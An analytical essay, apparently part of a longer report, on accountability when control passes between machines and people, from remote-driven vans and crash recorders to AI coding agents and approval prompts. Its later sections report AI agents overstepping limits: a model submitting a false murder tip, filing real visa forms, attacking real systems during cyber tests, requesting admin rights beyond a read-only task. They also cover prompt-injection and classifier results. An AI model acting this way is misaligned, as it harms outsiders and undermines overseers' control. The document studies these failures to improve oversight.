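The remote operator can more easily defend her conduct in the last two seconds. If she needs 1.5 seconds to respond and the connection adds 0.2, the van starts braking about four metres from the lorry, too late to prevent the crash. It is harder to decide whether she was already obliged to steer when the request arrived. If she was, German law could count the first eight seconds against her. Otherwise, the van may have had no driver during that time, and investigators should ask why it didn't enter its fallback state.

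The ordinance supports both readings. Remote driving may not begin until the operator has confirmed that she is ready, which suggests that a request alone doesn't make her the driver. But the words "obliged to steer" would add little if she could avoid the obligation by never pressing the button. The drafters knew that such transfers would happen, since an earlier draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), gives the example of a person taking over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area. The better reading is probably that her duty begins when a request reaches her and she is free to answer it. An operator who is steering another van cannot be obliged to steer this one, because the ordinance forbids steering both at once.

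In Britain, the user's liability could depend on a fraction of a second. If the van's transition period is ten seconds, a user who does nothing is immune at second 9.9 and has a driver's responsibilities at 10.1. A user who takes the wheel at second 8 and fails to avoid the lorry would be driving for the last two seconds, so she could be prosecuted when she would have been immune if she had done nothing. A court would presumably take the emergency into account. The company would also have to explain why its van hit a lorry at the end of the period, since a vehicle must cope safely with a user who doesn't respond.

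California's notice is the quickest way to hold the company to account, but it applies only if there was a moving violation. It doesn't compensate the injured man, who would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. J3016 classifies the operator as a remote driver once she takes over the steering, so the manufacturer's lawyer would probably focus on the two seconds after she accepted, while the operator's lawyer would focus on the eight seconds before.

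### When the handoff is the defect

The injured man could also argue that the handoff itself was badly designed. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes this easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account how people can be expected to use it.

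He could argue that the van's request came too late, that the operator's screen didn't show who had control, or that accepting control switched off the emergency brake. A manufacturer can easily foresee that an operator who is busy with another van will take eight seconds to respond, so a design that is safe only if she responds in two is plausibly defective. Her slowness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes him because, under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer might still try to recover some of the money from her employer.

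The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good logs. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to, the court must presume the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, but this would be difficult without records of the handoff.

A wrong answer from a remote assistant fits the directive less well, because the only services the directive covers are digital ones that a product needs to perform its functions. If a van cannot pass roadworks without a person's answer, one could argue that the answering service is part of the van, or equally that the person made a mistake at work. Courts will have to decide. Until then, a claimant would do better to challenge the question the assistant was asked, the screen the assistant used or the software's reliance on a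 single answer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The kerb robot's marking tool would do badly on the first of these. The article doesn't apply directly to road vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write future approval rules for those vehicles. The duties for other high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The parliamentary researchers in Berlin say the main remaining challenges include fitting liability law together with the new European AI rules and settling who pays between insurers and manufacturers.

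### What recorders can prove

All these rules depend on someone being able to show what happened and when. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a self-driving car in Germany that may require the person in the seat to take over must store its position, when and for how long the system was in use, and any takeover requests. UN Regulation 157, the international standard for automated lane-keeping systems, also requires a recorder. It logs when the system was activated and deactivated, when and why it issued a transition demand, when the driver overrode it, and when it started an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre (the controlled stop that follows an unanswered demand).

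A recorder like this can prove that the van requested help and that nobody took over, but not that the person noticed the request. Regulation 157 requires its timestamps to be accurate only to within one second, which is coarse for a case that depends on tenths of a second. The regulation also says the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after an unanswered demand, so precise timing matters most for a crash at second 10. An ordinary crash recorder may not capture the request at all, since many save only about five seconds before the impact.

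Records for remotely driven vehicles in Germany are more detailed. Bundesgesetzblatt lists 15 kinds of data, including speed, position, latency, the operator's identity and every command sent to the vehicle. After a crash, a near miss or a lost connection, the vehicle must save the data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event, and its keeper must promptly send them to the federal vehicle authority. Someone with a legal claim can also obtain the data from the keeper. These records are much better than a company's own summary, which the public had to rely on for Tesla's remote-driving crashes.

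But the saved period would start just when the van in the example made its request. Whatever led to the request would be missing, unless a fault had triggered an earlier recording. If the crash had come one second later, the request would be missing too. The ordinance doesn't list takeover requests among the data anyway, perhaps because it was written mainly for vehicles that a person drives remotely for the whole trip. The Road Traffic Act's list for autonomous vehicles includes the times at which a supervisor released a manoeuvre, but not when the vehicle asked her to. An investigator could therefore see when she answered without knowing how long she took.

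### Putting two clocks in order

A remote handoff leaves records in at least two places, the vehicle and the control room, and their clocks may disagree. Suppose the control room's log puts the operator's acceptance at second 8.9 and the van's log puts the impact at second 10. If each clock may be off by up to a second, she accepted control somewhere between 3.1 seconds before the crash and 0.9 seconds after it, so no one could tell from the logs whether she had control when the van hit the lorry.

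Engineers can measure the difference between the clocks by sending a message each way. The van sends a message at t₁ by its own clock, and the control room receives it at t₂ by its clock. The control room replies at t₃, and the van receives the reply at t₄. If both messages took equally long, the control room's clock is ahead by

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Say the four times are 100.00, 101.65, 101.75 and 100.40 seconds. The offset is (1.65 + 1.35) / 2 = 1.5 seconds. The two messages took 0.3 seconds in total, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.15 seconds, even if one message was much slower than the other. The operator's acceptance at 8.9 was therefore at 7.4 on the van's clock, about 2.6 seconds before the impact.

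It also helps if the van logs when it received her acceptance and when it gave her control. The same clock then times both events and the impact, so the order of all three is clear even if the control room's clock is badly wrong. The control room's log is still necessary because only it records when the request appeared on her screen. If each message carries a number, investigators can match the two logs and see whether any message went missing.

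### The minimum record

The entries below are roughly the minimum an investigator would need to reconstruct a remote handoff. The last column compares them with the data the German ordinance requires for remote driving.

| Entry | What it helps to settle | Required in Germany? |
|---|---|---|
| Every change of control and what caused it | Who was driving | The time, but not always the cause |
| The request, its wording and any deadline | When a duty to respond may have begun | No |
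| When the request appeared and what the operator's screen showed | What she could have known | No |
| Who she was and what other requests she had open | Whether she was able to respond | Her identity only |
| Acceptance, refusal or no answer | Whether she took control | Only the start of remote driving |
| Each command, and whether the vehicle followed, changed or refused it | Whose decision moved the vehicle | The command only |
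| Which protections were on and which of them acted | Whether an override mattered | Yes |
| Delay in both directions and any lost connection | Whether her picture and commands were up to date | Yes |
| Speed, position and acceleration | What situation she inherited | Yes |
| Start of the fallback state | Whether the vehicle tried to protect people by itself | Yes |
| Software version | Which rules the vehicle was following | Yes |
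| Offset between the clocks | The order of events | No |

The German list covers the vehicle well but the operator's side of the handoff poorly. An investigator could use it to work out the van's speed when the operator took over, but not whether she had three other requests open or whether the lorry was visible on her screen. Those last two facts bear on blame more than almost anything else in the table.

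Some of the missing entries, such as a request, a deadline and a clock offset, take only a few bytes each. Video takes more storage and raises privacy concerns, both for people on the street and for operators whose employers could use it to watch them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the picture exactly as the operator saw it, from shortly before each request until shortly after control returns, and to delete it after a few weeks unless somebody reports harm. A recording from the van's own cameras is a poor substitute because it may be sharper than the compressed, delayed picture that reached her. Without the original picture, nobody can test whether other operators would have made the same mistake.

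## Handing work between people and AI agents

After a crash, investigators often can't find out what the remote operator saw. An AI agent that works on a computer leaves a much fuller record, because most of what it reads and does is text that software can store. Such an agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running commands, filling in web forms or sending email. The model takes the place of the policy, and the person who set the task takes the place of the remote operator.

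Suppose a developer at the delivery company asks a coding agent to remove the 40 test accounts from the customer database. The agent writes a command that would delete every account whose surname begins with "Test", including those of 12 real customers named Testa or Tester. It shows her the command and asks her to approve it by pressing "yes", the 43rd such request of the afternoon.

### Who decides at each handoff

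Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's original default was to ask the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user had authority over each step, but could give up some of it by writing a standing rule that allowed certain commands, or nearly all of it by turning off the permission checks.

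In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user therefore regains authority over work that has repeatedly run into trouble and that she had little reason to watch. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

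Plan approval happens earlier in the work, when the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the user accepts or rejects the list. In the example, the plan would include the step "delete the test accounts", and the developer would be right to accept it. The mistake is in the command that carries out the plan, so her power to reject the plan would not protect the 12 customers.

An agent asks a clarifying question only if it decides there is something to ask. Asking whether to include people named Tester would have exposed the mistake at once, but an agent that is highly confident in the wrong pattern won't ask, just as a delivery robot won't request help with a scene it has confidently misread.

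An agent that uses a web browser may stop at a login or payment page and ask the user to take over. If the designers hide her typing from the agent to protect her password, the agent resumes with incomplete knowledge of what she did. Suppose it is booking a train and a hotel for Tuesday, and she changes the train to Wednesday while paying. If the agent continues from its earlier notes, it will book the hotel for the wrong night. To avoid this, it needs to reread the page before doing anything else.

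| Handoff | Who decides what happens next | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user, one action at a time | The agent waits |
| Standing rule, or checks turned off | The agent, within what the user allowed earlier | The agent continues |
| Auto mode | The agent, unless the classifier blocks it | The agent continues |
| Plan approval | The user decides on the plan, the agent on how to carry it out | The agent waits |
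| Clarifying question | The agent decides whether to ask, the user what to answer | The agent usually waits |
| Browser takeover | The user, until she returns control | The agent waits |
| Interruption | The user, if she is watching | The agent continues |

### How often people approve, and how well they check

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, and few people have such preferences about a simple command like listing files.

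A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

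Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers make different mistakes, but here they tended to miss the same commands.

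The testers were working on code that did not belong to them, so they had little to lose. A developer looking after her own customers' accounts would probably do better, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic, which has a product to sell, does not report in its comparison how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

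Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so those with riskier work may have kept manual approval for that reason. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

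Many users would not have done careful manual review anyway. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and about 62 percent had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A classifier that misses 11 percent is a large improvement over no check at all.

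### Who stops the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

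Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the numbers could also rise for more ordinary reasons. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent at each prompt, so they have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent.

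On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and sought approval before an action in only 11 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, which can't be determined from the number of questions it asks.

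Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

Anthropic also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. That figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for simple ones (87 percent), so people were less involved where mistakes were probably harder to spot. A survey of practitioners by Pan and others (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more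 likely to accept code written by agents.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and systems. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there.

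Whoever wrote the instruction presumably had ordinary web pages in mind and did not expect the model to come across a murder inquiry. The model acted as though it had permission to fill in any form it found. The police were entitled to decide whether a machine could send them invented tips, but they did not know that the model had done so.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police then found it in the site's records, where it had been classed as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The harm was small because the spam filter caught the tip. If it hadn't, detectives could have gone 11 weeks without knowing that a machine had made the tip up.

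Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing stored transcripts, which it began doing in July. Police can make little use of a complete record until someone reads it and contacts them.

The company answered for the incident as a whole. It notified the police, published its report, said it was changing its training, and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. These steps provided much of the accountability needed, but they did not establish whose job it had been to consider which pages the model might reach. This is the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

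### A practice form that would not load

In another case in the same report, the model was supposed to work on a practice form. Park explains that it used the real form when the practice one did not load. Fortune adds that the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies the site as the State Department's and counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Those details are less certain because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

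The task's designers seem to have assumed that the practice form would be there, and that the agent would give up if it wasn't. The agent's task was to produce a completed form, and a real form was available. Apparently nobody had defined a fallback state or told the agent that stopping was an acceptable result.

Anthropic calls most of the reported cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. According to Park, Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of these cases by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network more clearly. But it adds that users set ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic checks. That seems right, because people use agents partly to avoid having to foresee every problem, such as a missing form.

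Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Cross reports that a White House task force then told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional."

### A simulation that was online

In four earlier and more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same partner had built all four tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

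This resembles mode confusion, except that the machine had the wrong information about the mode. The systems' owners did not know about any test. SecurityWeek reports that in one January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its written reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in 1 percent. When Anthropic asked afterwards, the model consistently said it had believed its actions were sanctioned. It had also repeatedly tried to abandon the task once it could not reach its target.

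A false belief excuses an action only if knowing the truth would have changed the action. Anthropic tested this with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, by altering a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So correcting the instructions would not have been enough for that model. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done.

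Mythos 5 also went beyond its task in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the agent took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and relied on the agent to stay within the exercise.

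In the case of the misconfigured tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, came to light in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. It notified everyone affected.

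According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This gives the agent a fallback state and brings in a person while she can still intervene.

### Where agents resemble physical machines

A developer who runs several agents has a queue of requests, as Waymo's remote staff do. If six agents each need a decision every three minutes and each decision takes her 20 seconds, she spends two thirds of her time on approvals. With nine agents, approvals take all her time. Delays usually just annoy her, whereas a robotaxi that waits too long can block an ambulance, but she can avoid them by turning the checks off.

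Permission prompts are often as narrow as the question about the school bus. The developer sees the command and can approve or reject it, but she has to work out for herself that it will delete 52 accounts when she asked for 40 to be deleted.

The developer's information can also be out of date. If the agent lists the test accounts at ten o'clock, a colleague gives one of them to a real customer at noon, and the developer approves the deletion at three, she has approved a list that is no longer correct. As with the kerb operator's mark, the software should check the approval against current data before acting on it.

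Modes can be just as confusing. Auto mode suspends very broad standing rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A cautious developer who leaves auto mode to approve everything herself may therefore get neither a prompt nor an automatic check for those programs. She would be less protected than before without realizing it. Showing her the standing rules when she switches would help.

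If the deletion goes wrong, the log will record her approval, which makes her an obvious moral crumple zone. Anthropic's experiment is close to the 100-operator test suggested earlier for the school-bus question. In it, 86 percent of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and about 95 percent did so late in a session. The deletion command looked far more innocent and was her 43rd prompt, so she has a good defence, and a better one than the people who decided to rely on a 43rd approval.

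### Where they differ

Agents can act much faster than vehicles. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running in a data centre) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran. A person with a stop button who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would have been of little use. A robot can reduce this problem by driving slowly, and an agent can reduce it by working in stages, such as deleting one account and checking the result before deleting the rest.

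Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the developer interrupts one that is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format, she may end up with 4,000 records in one format, 6,000 in the other, and software that can read only one of the formats. This is more like losing a telesurgery connection while the kidney has no blood supply than like a robotaxi pulling over. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which provides a good fallback state, but emails that have already been sent can't be reversed this way.

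Remote vehicle operators look at camera images, which don't depend on how the policy has interpreted the scene. The user of an agent often relies on a summary written by the agent. If the model has mistaken Mr Testa for a test account, it will report that it removed the test accounts, and the report will look correct. Ordinary software could take the important figures directly from the log, and a figure such as "52 accounts deleted" would reveal the mistake.

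Outsiders can also instruct an agent by hiding commands in a web page, because agents read commands and content in the same form. This is known as prompt injection. An agent that obeys gives authority to someone whom neither the user nor the company chose. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

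The great advantage of software is that people can rehearse and undo much of what it does. The developer could run the deletion on a copy of the database and count the missing accounts. If she notices the mistake later, she can restore the 12 customers' accounts from a backup. Nobody can rehearse a delivery with the same pedestrian about to step backwards. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

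Claude made those estimates from single actions, with little information about what happened next, so the true figure could be quite different. Even at this low rate, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly. They are probably concentrated in jobs like customer service, so the chance would be lower for most coding and much higher for some other work.

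Undoing an action also works only if someone notices the problem in time. On the afternoon of 18 July, Anthropic could have sent the Philadelphia police one email asking them to delete the tip.

### Clearer delegation and better records

Kok Tin Gan, who co-founded the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, expects more incidents. He told PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the problem is increasingly governing what authority agents have and "which actions require approval". The simplest way to start is to write a scope that lists the target, the permitted actions and what the agent should do if it gets stuck. The practice-form case suggests the last item is the easiest to forget.

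Software has to enforce the scope of delegated authority, since an agent may exceed it while trying to be useful. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. An agent should never obtain more authority than the person delegated, even when the extra authority would make the task easier.

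Auto mode will not approve a few actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This makes responsibility clearer than another "yes" button would, because she has to take a deliberate step.

Chan and colleagues (2024), cited in Anthropic's February study, assessed whether agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible. With an identifier on the false tip, the police could have learned within a day that a machine had sent it and whom to call. But websites would have to look for identifiers, and people who misuse agents on purpose would leave them out.

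Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one session. The logs may therefore be split between the model's maker, which has the requests, the customer, which has the instructions, and a website, which has the submitted form, with nobody able to put them in order. A task number on every request and action would solve much of this problem, as numbered messages would for a van and its control room. A useful record of the deletion could be quite short.

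| Entry | In the example |
|---|---|
| The task in the user's words | "Remove the test accounts" |
| The scope | 40 listed accounts and no others |
| What permitted the action | Her approval, a standing rule or the classifier |
| What she saw when she approved | The command, without the number of accounts |
| What changed | 52 accounts deleted |
| How long it can be undone | Until the company overwrites last night's backup |

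The third entry matters most for assigning blame. If a standing rule from March permitted the deletion, the developer never saw the command, so an investigator should ask who wrote the rule and whether that person knew it still applied.

### More approvals, less scrutiny

Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company would gain commercially if regulators agreed. Its February data also come from its own users, most of them in software, where people can test a result before relying on it. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A hospital that let an agent manage prescriptions, for example, could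 not assume that staff watching it would notice a wrong dose.

The evidence does, though, support Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action. A reviewer who refuses 17 percent of dangerous commands at first and 5 percent after 50 prompts is a poor safeguard that gets worse with use. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, an agent would ask for approval less than once per 100 actions on average, so its user's refusal rate would stay near 17 percent.

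Even the better figure is only 17 percent, so the prompts have to improve as well as become rarer. The developer would probably have refused a request that read "delete 52 accounts, 12 of which placed an order this month". Her employer could test its prompts by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as the research vendor did, and counting how many people refuse it. If only one in seven does, the company should stop treating approval as a safeguard, and it should certainly not discipline the people who approved the request.
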